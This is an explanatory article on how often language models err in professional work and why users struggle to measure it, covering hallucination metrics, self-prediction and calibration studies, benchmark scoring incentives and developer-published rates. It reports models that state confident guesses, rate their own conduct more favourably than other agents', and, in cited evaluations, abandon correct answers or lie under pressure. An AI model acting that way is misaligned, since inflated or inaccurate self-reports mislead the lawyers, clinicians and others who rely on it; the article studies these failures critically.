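# How often language models are wrong in legal, medical and financial work, and why users cannot easily find out

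## What counts as an error, and who reports the rate

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Lawyers use language models to research and draft memos, clinicians to look up treatments and summarise records, and finance professionals to read filings and calculate figures. Some of what the models write is false. An *error rate* is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number examined, and it is meaningful only once the examiner has decided what counts as "wrong" and what counts as one "output". People who rely on language models at work seldom have a reliable error rate for the work they do.

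Suppose a lawyer has a client, a supplier, who wants to sue over an invoice that has gone unpaid for years. The lawyer asks a model whether the client still has time to sue. A minute later she has a well-organised three-page memo with the limitation period, the statute that sets it, four court decisions and the filing deadline. It reads like the work of a competent colleague. How likely is it to contain a serious mistake?

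### Why a false sentence can read like a true one

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The company that built the model first trained it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until it gave high probability to the words people had written. The company then trained it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rated well.

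If a model's training text discussed a court decision many times, the most likely name for the case is usually the right one. If the text rarely mentioned the decision, the model still produces a plausible name, with a volume, page and year in the proper places. It writes fluently because it has learned the general patterns of legal prose from many examples, but it may never have learned the specific fact that a citation depends on. A lawyer can therefore tell very little about whether a citation is right from the quality of the writing. Many professional products search a database first and give the model the documents they find. This helps, but the model still has to describe each document and can do so incorrectly.

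### Kinds of error

The memo could cite a decision that no court ever issued, which the lawyer can catch in a minute by looking up the case. The memo could also cite a real decision for something the court did not hold. A quick lookup may then mislead her, because she may stop checking once she sees that the case exists. To catch this error, she has to read the decision.

The sources might all be sound but the reasoning bad, for instance if the memo gives the right limitation period but counts it from the date of the contract instead of the day payment fell due. The law might be out of date, because a model's training text ends at some point and most of it is older than that. Or every sentence might be correct, but the memo might leave out that a written acknowledgement of the debt restarts the limitation period in this jurisdiction.

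Checking the sentences in an answer doesn't reveal what was left out, so a count of false statements misses omissions. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one test of coding agents. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the newer model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers on that test.

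*Hallucination*, the usual term in this field, means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. It includes invented cases and, under most definitions, real cases that are misdescribed. It does not include omissions, and sources differ on whether it includes outdated law and faulty arithmetic, so a hallucination rate depends on the definition used.

Errors also differ in severity. A wrong page number in a citation embarrasses the lawyer, while a wrong filing date can make the client lose the whole claim. In a clinic, a misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose are both errors. A rate that counts them equally is hard to act on, and a rate that counts only serious errors depends on who decides which errors are serious.

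### Claims, memos and tasks

A firm might check 100 such memos, each making 20 factual claims, and find that 20 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. The *claim-level rate*, the share of factual claims that are wrong, is then 1%. The *response-level rate*, the share of whole answers that contain at least one error of the kind counted, is 20% if each error is in a different memo but 1% if all 20 are in the same one.

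The usual way to get from claims to memos without checking any memos is to assume independence, meaning that an error in one claim makes an error in the next no more likely. With a claim-level rate *p* and *n* claims, the chance that every claim is right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the response-level rate is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of the 20 claims in the lawyer's memo has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. For a report of 50 claims at the same rate, it is nearly 40%. To reduce the 20-claim memo's risk to 5%, the model would have to get no more than about one claim in 390 wrong. To account for severity, *p* can be limited to the rate of serious errors. If one wrong claim in five is serious, that rate is 0.2% per claim, and the chance of a serious error in the memo is about 4%. The lawyer was asking for a figure like this last one,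 though the inputs here are only illustrative.

Errors are often not independent. A model bases each sentence on the text before it, so a wrong limitation period on the first page tends to lead to a wrong filing date on the second and wrong advice at the end. Errors also cluster by subject. Say nine memos in ten concern familiar law, where 0.1% of claims are wrong, and the tenth concerns an obscure area, where 9.1% are. The average is still 1% of claims, but the share of memos with an error drops from 18% to about 10%, even if errors within each memo are independent. The risk is about 2% for a memo on familiar law and 85% for one on obscure law, so a lawyer who knew only the average would spend too much time checking the familiar memos and far too little on the obscure ones.

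The claim-level rate also depends on how the *grader*, the person or model that decides whether an output is wrong, divides the text into claims. A sentence giving the court, the year and the holding of a decision can count as one claim or three. Dividing the text more finely tends to add easy claims to the denominator, which lowers the rate without improving the memo.

Some testers count errors by whole task. A lawyer's task might include a memo, a letter to the other side and a court filing, and a serious mistake in any of them makes the whole task a failure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Work can fall short of such a standard without containing a false statement, so a task failure rate differs from a hallucination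 rate, but it may be closer to what an employer cares about.

### The AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate"

One widely quoted figure, whose denominator few readers would guess, comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). This test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business, and was meant to measure both a model's knowledge and how well it recognises the gaps. Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed the questions it had made public and those that had become too easy to separate the models, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or faulty (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, in free text and without tools such as web search.

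An answer can be correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. This is measured because a test that counts only correct answers does not penalize wrong guesses. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis (2025) built a net score that gives one point for a correct answer, minus one for an incorrect answer and zero for declining to answer.

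In November 2026 the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, as Artificial Analysis reported. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 11% and 4%. It would be a bad misreading to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra gets most questions wrong. With accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

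*w* = (1 − *a*)*h*

Gemini 4 Carbon was 58% accurate, so its share is 0.42 × 0.11, or 4.6%. Gemini 4 Argon was 48% accurate, so its share is 0.52 × 0.04, or 2.1%.

The same article gives a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 but no accuracy. The net score is *a* − *w* in percentage points, and solving for *a* gives about 65%. The same relation gives a hallucination rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67. Artificial Analysis' November article does not state an accuracy for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it ranks the model below only Fable 5.2, which places it between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

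| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% (derived) | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% (derived) | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–79% (inferred) | 59% | 12–21% |

The models' ranking depends on which column of the table is used. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets many more questions right. Someone choosing between the two by hallucination rate would therefore pick the one that is wrong more often. Gemini 4 Argon gives the fewest wrong answers in the table, but it fails to give a fully correct answer more than half the time.

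A weak model can also have a low hallucination rate, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In the current results, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort, but Artificial Analysis puts it at 4% at medium effort.

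None of these percentages applies directly to the lawyer's memo. The questions are deliberately hard, and when the company removed the easy ones, most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed. A product that searches case law before answering may also have a different error rate from a model working without tools. Artificial Analysis breaks the net scores down by domain, including law, but scales them relative to the other models in the test. The scaled scores help in choosing a model for legal questions, but they don't show how often any model is wrong.

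### Who supplies the figure

If the lawyer asks the model how often it is wrong, the answer is *model self-report*, text about its own accuracy that the model generates the same way it generated the memo. The answer may not be based on any measurement.

A professional who wants to know how often a model is wrong could look for a figure from the *developer*, the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers report test results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a model's release, and occasionally publish rates from production traffic, the requests that real users send. The professional probably bought the software from a *vendor*, a company that sells a product built on such a model, and the vendor may advertise its own accuracy figure. All of these figures are company self-reports. People also call a model's own statements "self-reported", which is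 unfortunate because a company's figure should at least rest on a test that somebody ran. However, the company chose the test, the conditions and the number to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the scores were the maximum at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the model's system card how it ran the evaluations.

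Outside testers have less reason to flatter a product, though they are not always fully independent of the industry. Harvey, which sells legal AI software, supplied the 120 private tasks in a legal test run by Artificial Analysis and helped build the test's current version. The tasks span 24 practice areas, and a panel of three judges grades the work criterion by criterion. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This test comes much closer to the lawyer's question than a set of factual questions does, though it may not cover her own product, prompts or area of law.

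That leaves her own experience, which does concern the right product and the right kind of work. But she would have to check many memos before an error count meant much, and the count would include only the errors she noticed. If she accepted a memo without checking it, she will remember it as correct. She will remember the memo that left out the acknowledgement of the debt the same way, unless the other side brings up the acknowledgement.

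## What a model says when asked how often it is wrong

The lawyer with the limitation memo can ask the model for its error rate over many answers ("How often do you get limitation periods wrong?") or for the chance that one answer is right ("How sure are you of this filing date?"). Models are bad at estimating their error rates, but they do better at judging a single answer, at least when the subject is trivia.

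### Asking for a rate

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. One measured accuracy on exam questions, and the other eight covered conduct such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects, lying under pressure, or breaking an airline's booking rules while working as its customer service agent. The study covered six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It ran each of the larger models once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, which made twelve entries in total.

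Each evaluation has several conditions. On the exam questions, each subject is a condition, and the measured rate is the share of questions in that subject that the model gets right. The researchers measured the rates, then described each situation to the model and asked in how many "out of 100 situations like this" it would show the behavior being measured. The model had to reply with a single number. For each model and evaluation, the researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measurements, and 0 means they don't track them at all. A model that gave the same number every time scored 0.

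| Basis for the prediction | Average over all nine evaluations | Exam accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test items in view | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same items in view | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same items in view | +0.35 | +0.62 |
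| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

A model's direct answer is almost useless as a guide to where it will misbehave or fail (+0.04). Llama 3.3 70B, asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, replied 0% for every subject. Showing a model the exact items improves its answers, but the improvement is just as large when the question is about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every other model's behaviour. The answers matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and the other models' behaviour at +0.25, so even the useful part of a self-description is mostly about AI systems as a group.

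The larger models did not do detectably better. Their direct answers scored 0.02 higher than the small models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest gain is possible. The experiment ran between June and August 2026, so it did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The exam column is the closest to the lawyer's question, because one minus accuracy is an error rate. The same subjects were largely hard for all the models, and by Blandfort and Pawar's estimate, only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to a particular model. Since there was almost nothing model-specific to report, it is unsurprising that a model's answer about itself did not beat a generic one. The +0.06 is harder to excuse, because the direct answers missed nearly all of a strong common pattern of easy and hard subjects,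 which other models' scores captured at +0.83.

Blandfort and Pawar do not treat this column as a pure test of self-knowledge, because a model predicting its accuracy has to predict its answer and also judge whether that answer is correct. This distinction matters for a theory of introspection, but much less for a lawyer, who gets a poor forecast either way. If she wants to know which areas of law need extra checking, other models' measured scores by subject are probably a better guide than any self-assessment from the model.

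Correlation doesn't measure the overall level of a model's estimates, so a model could rank every subject perfectly while stating all its accuracies 20 points too high. On the exam questions, models understated their accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points when they had only a description, and so overstated their error rate, but they overstated their accuracy by 7 points when they saw the actual questions. Because the direction of the bias changes, a user can't apply a standard correction. In both cases the models rated themselves more highly than "capable AI agents in general", by 7 points with only a description and by 2 points with the questions.

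The bias was more consistent in direction for conduct that reflects badly on a model. Across the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, direct answers about the model were 15 points lower than answers to the same question about agents in general.

### No record of past errors

A model ordinarily has no memory of its past mistakes, whereas a person who has drafted limitation memos for ten years remembers some of the ones that went wrong. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed while people use it. If a judge rejects a citation three months after the model wrote it, the next conversation still starts from the same weights and whatever text the software supplies. Some products save notes from earlier conversations, but a note that the model drafted a memo doesn't show whether the memo was right unless somebody checked it and added the result.

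When a user asks for an error rate, the model produces a plausible reply from what it learned in training, which included much text about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar think this is why the answers are so generic, and point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Their data fit this explanation. Among the smaller models, predictions of exam accuracy from a description correlated more strongly with one another (+0.38) than with the accuracy of the model that made them (+0.12).

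When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates in other conditions, the average correlation rose to +0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted better from the same records, at +0.28. The useful information was in the records, and the models that produced them were no better than another model at using them.

They also trained four models further on records of their own behaviour. This improved the models' narrow predictions about themselves but also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training. The gains did not extend to other kinds of behaviour. A law firm with a log of checked memos would do better to count the errors in it.

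### Measuring confidence in a single answer

Asking a model "How sure are you of this filing date?" is more promising than asking how often it is wrong. The model has access to the answer in question, and the computation that produced it may carry some information about how close the alternatives came. Blandfort and Pawar draw the same distinction, separating a property of one reply, which can exist in the computation behind it, from a rate over thousands of replies, which does not exist in any one of them. Still, only testing can show how reliable a reply of "95% sure" is.

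*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it attaches an 80% confidence are right. Suppose the lawyer asks 20 questions, gets a confidence with each answer and later checks them all. These results are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
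|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = (10/20 × 5) + (5/20 × 20) + (5/20 × 20) = 12.5 points, or 0.125

A score of zero is perfect. This model is overconfident at every confidence level. In real data, confidences take many values, so researchers sort them into bins before comparing averages.

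*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The lawyer has 14 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, which makes 84 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 54 pairs and the two tie in 21, so the AUROC is (54 + 10.5)/84, or 0.77. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

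A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If this model had stated 70% for all 20 answers, its ECE would be zero, since 14 of the 20 are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the percentages would not help the lawyer choose which answers to check first. If it had instead halved every confidence in the table, its AUROC would still be 0.77, but its ECE would rise to 0.29. The lawyer needs a good AUROC to choose which answers to check, but to decide whether she can skip a check, she needs the percentages to match how often the answers are right.

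Neither measure is an error rate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong but has a calibration error of zero, because it attaches 0% confidence to every answer.

### Trivia and professional work

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable a model's stated confidence is when the user simply asks for it. The researchers put 100 trivia questions from the public TriviaQA collection to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a short answer together with its confidence in that answer. The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one question whose answer was disputed, leaving 99.

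DeepSeek Flash got 91% of the questions right, with an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of about 0.03. Claude Sonnet 5 got 92% right, with an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of about 0.05. A user who checked the least confident answers first would have found most of the errors quickly.

But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and the other model eight, so each AUROC depends heavily on how confident the model was in a few wrong answers. If DeepSeek Flash had made one more error and stated it with more confidence than any of its correct answers, its AUROC would have dropped to about 0.86. Meyer and colleagues describe their statistical power as limited.

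The models' stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. In a separate call, they showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. DeepSeek Flash now averaged 78% confidence, well below its 91% accuracy. They then asked again with different wording, and once more for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. The answers stayed the same, but the confidence values moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of them crossed 80%. If a firm checked every answer below 80% confidence, rewording the question could change whether it checked up to one answer in eleven.

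Asking the model again is a popular alternative, on the theory that its answer will vary only if it is guessing. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question and used the level of agreement as the confidence. This was the weakest signal in the study, with AUROCs of only 0.77 and 0.79. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. A lawyer who asks "are you sure?" and gets the same date again may therefore still have the wrong date.

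The good trivia results may not carry over to her work, for several reasons. A trivia question usually has one short answer that many documents state. Her memo has 20 claims, some of which depend on her client's invoices or on a recent change in the law. The missing written acknowledgement has no confidence rating, because the model never wrote a sentence about it. Meyer and colleagues tested longer text on a small scale, using 100 claims from biographies by DeepSeek Flash. The model averaged 92% confidence on claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% on claims that it contradicted. Confidence was lower on the contradicted claims, as it should be, but few readers would treat 83% as a warning, and there were only five such claims. The researchers did not test legal or medical work, and they warn that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields.

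Correcting a model's confidence on one set of trivia questions can work poorly on another. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, corrected small models' confidences using TriviaQA answers known to be right or wrong, then used the corrected figures to decide which questions from PopQA, another trivia collection, the models should answer. With a 75% threshold, this method scored worse than adding a line to the prompt that allowed the reply "I abstain", which made the models decline almost every question.

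On a task that calls for judgement, a model's stated confidence can be no guide to whether it is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. DeepSeek V4 had an average confidence of 88% but was right only 23% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, while Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of 67% and was right 94% of the time.

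Lee's study shows that a model can do no better than chance on a task while reporting high confidence, which good results on trivia might lead people to rule out. The study can't show how often this happens, since Lee used only three texts and picked them because the writers' styles ran against the stereotypes for their ages. A lawyer's question about whether a court would find a delay reasonable may be more like Lee's task than like TriviaQA. That is a guess, but an AUROC from trivia doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers to such legal questions.

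### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Models often give a definite answer when an honest expert would say she didn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, offered a two-part explanation. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts with *pretraining*, the first stage of a model's training. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help you work out another person's. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model fresh from pretraining will get such facts wrong at a rate roughly equal to or higher than the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate. The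 docket number of an obscure decision is presumably a similar kind of fact.

This first part doesn't explain why the errors persist, since developers could teach models in later training to decline to answer. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

The second part concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Developers use scores like these to choose between versions of a model and between training methods, so over time they favour versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly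 less than it gave an answer containing some false statements.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) compare two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. On this test, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary test had come from declining to answer, not from knowing less.

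The proposed cure is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The average score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*:

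*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a model whose best guess has an 80% chance of being right, the numbers work out like this:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Average score from answering at *p* = 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.8 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |
| 99% | 99 | −19.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula yields 3, as in the 2026 version.) The net score on AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so a model still gains by answering when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A threshold of 50% is far too low for a filing date. If the lawyer thinks a wrong date does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, she should want the model to decline unless it is more than 99% sure.

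The argument is better at explaining why models answer than why they leave out "probably". A model could guess and say that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstained leaves no place for hedged ones, and suggest that tests should find a way to score them.

Other parts of training may contribute to the certainty. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4 as an example of a model whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, but less closely afterwards. In 2026, Moon found a similar change in four families of small open models. The gap between the probability a model gave its chosen option and its actual accuracy grew by about 9 points between an early stage of further training and the next,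 which taught the models to produce answers that raters prefer. Moon compared public versions of the models rather than running a controlled training experiment, so something else about that stage could be responsible.

### Tests of the scoring account

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they did not. The safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its score with one point deducted per wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer that advertised accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out. In another version, the prompt stated the scoring rule, and the safeguard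 picked the better answer instead of declining when wrong answers carried no penalty. This version improved the score at every penalty level.

This supports the claim about incentives. It is weaker evidence that benchmark scoring *caused* today's models to guess, because the researchers did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that in 2025. Their models trained for one particular penalty did better at high penalties than a system that applied a confidence threshold from outside, but a single model trained to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt stated responded only weakly. Moon also cites work from 2026 in which models trained with an option to abstain could end up abstaining every time. Changing the reward evidently changes how often a model answers, but getting it to decline the right questions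 is harder.

Telling existing models the penalty has had mixed results. The four models in the 2026 paper mostly declined more often as the threshold rose, but they still answered far too many questions. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, lower than if it had declined all 4,326 questions.

Moon examined the proposal most closely, testing 12 versions of small open models on a set of trivia questions. With the rule stated at a 75% threshold, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. The models responded to the offered phrase but hardly at all to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more, but with the added line, the share they declined fell by 0.8 points. Without the line, it also fell slightly.

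A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. Even with the probability supplied, the models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. These models are much smaller than the ones lawyers use, and the larger models in the 2026 paper did respond to the threshold. Still, frequent "I don't know" replies are not proof that a model is taking the consequences of an error into account.

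*I-CALM* (2026) describes a version that a user could try without retraining the model. In the prompt, the user states payoffs for answering and abstaining, asks the model for its confidence and adds short instructions about honesty and humility. According to Moon's summary, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. The lawyer would therefore probably do better to tell the model that "I don't know" is a welcome reply than to describe the consequences of a missed deadline, but she would then have to watch for the model declining questions it could have answered correctly.

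The scoring account also explains only some of the errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers can come from repeating common human misconceptions as well as from guessing. The 2025 paper acknowledges that models also copy errors from their training text. Penalties discourage an answer only when the model assigns it a low probability. If most of the training text gives a limitation period that the legislature has since changed, the model may assign a 95% probability to the old period. Even if it followed the scoring rule perfectly, it would then still give the old period under any penalty below 19.

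## The error rates that model developers publish

A developer can measure how often its model is wrong by sampling the requests that users send, generating replies and checking them. OpenAI published error rates measured this way in 2025. Since April 2026, its system cards have instead given results from tests on conversations that users had reported as wrong. These tests can show whether a new model improves on the last one, but not how often either is wrong in ordinary use.

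### GPT-5 on real requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a language model with web access to look for factual errors in replies to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. People then judged the claims that this grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, 25% disagreement is a lot when the error rate being measured is below 5%.

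OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives error rates in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The average response had 7.2 correct claims.

The two percentages are surprisingly close. If 7.2 claims are 95.5% of the total, the average response had about 7.5 claims. With independent errors, the share of responses containing at least one would be 1 − 0.955^7.5, or about 29%, which is six times the published figure. The same calculation gives a similar gap for the other models in the chart:

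| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response (derived) | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main (faster version) | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o (older) | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 (older, reasoning) | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |

Part of the gap exists because the claim-level rate includes minor errors and the response-level rate doesn't. If errors were independent, major errors in only 0.65% of claims, or about one in seven of all errors, would produce the response-level rate of 4.8%. Clustering of errors within responses probably explains some of the gap too.

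Clustering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. A hundred average responses contained about 34 wrong claims. If all of these were major, fewer than five responses would have to contain them all, with about seven in each, which is nearly every claim in a response of ordinary length. If even half were major, those responses would have to average three or four major errors each. So most of the errors were probably minor by the grader's standard.

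That standard may not suit the lawyer with the limitation memo. A date that is a week off could lose her the case, though it often does no harm in ChatGPT conversations in general, which is what the grader was judging. She might prefer to know what share of responses contain any error, but the published figures only show that it is between 5% and 34%.

OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on public sets of prompts. Two sets, together called LongFact, ask for detailed accounts of objects or concepts, and a third, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* charts the results with web search, and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts them without it. Another test used SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which Kalai and colleagues compared models. One card therefore has hallucination rates for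 one model that range from 0.7% to 40%:

| Test of gpt-5-thinking | Web search | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact and FActScore | On | Claims | 0.7–1.0% |
| LongFact and FActScore | Off | Claims | 1.1–3.7% |
| ChatGPT production prompts | On | Claims | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA | Off | Questions | 40% |

The error rate on real requests was more than four times the rate on the public prompts with search on, although both are calculated per claim. The lower figure measures how well the model writes about well-documented subjects. Outsiders can check it more easily, however, because the prompts and OpenAI's grading instructions are public.

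### The same model four months later

OpenAI tested production prompts again for OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2 that December. Its description of the method is much the same as in August, with a web-connected grader, a claim-level rate and a response-level rate for major errors. The overall rates appear in charts, without numbers in the text. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported them as follows:

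| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If Aigazine's numbers are right, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell by three-quarters in four months while its response-level error rate rose by half. An improved model or a stricter grader should have moved both rates in the same direction.

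A likely explanation is that the average response now had more claims, either because the answers were longer or because the grader divided them more finely. With 1.1% of claims wrong, responses must average at least 6.6 claims for 7.3% of them to contain an error. If they still averaged 7.5 claims, as in August, nearly every wrong claim would have to be major and the only one in its response. If one error in seven was major, as in the independent case above, the average response would need nearly 50 claims.

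OpenAI's card doesn't explain why GPT-5's error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that OpenAI ran its factuality test at maximum reasoning effort with search enabled, and that the models used as graders "may make errors themselves". Maximum effort might lead to longer answers, and the prompts or the version of GPT-5 may also have changed. Whatever the cause, the drop is poor evidence that GPT-5 had become four times as reliable.

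OpenAI's two descriptions of GPT-5.2 also differ in tone. In the card, it said GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or "slightly better". In the announcement, it wrote that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 and that this meant fewer mistakes for professionals.

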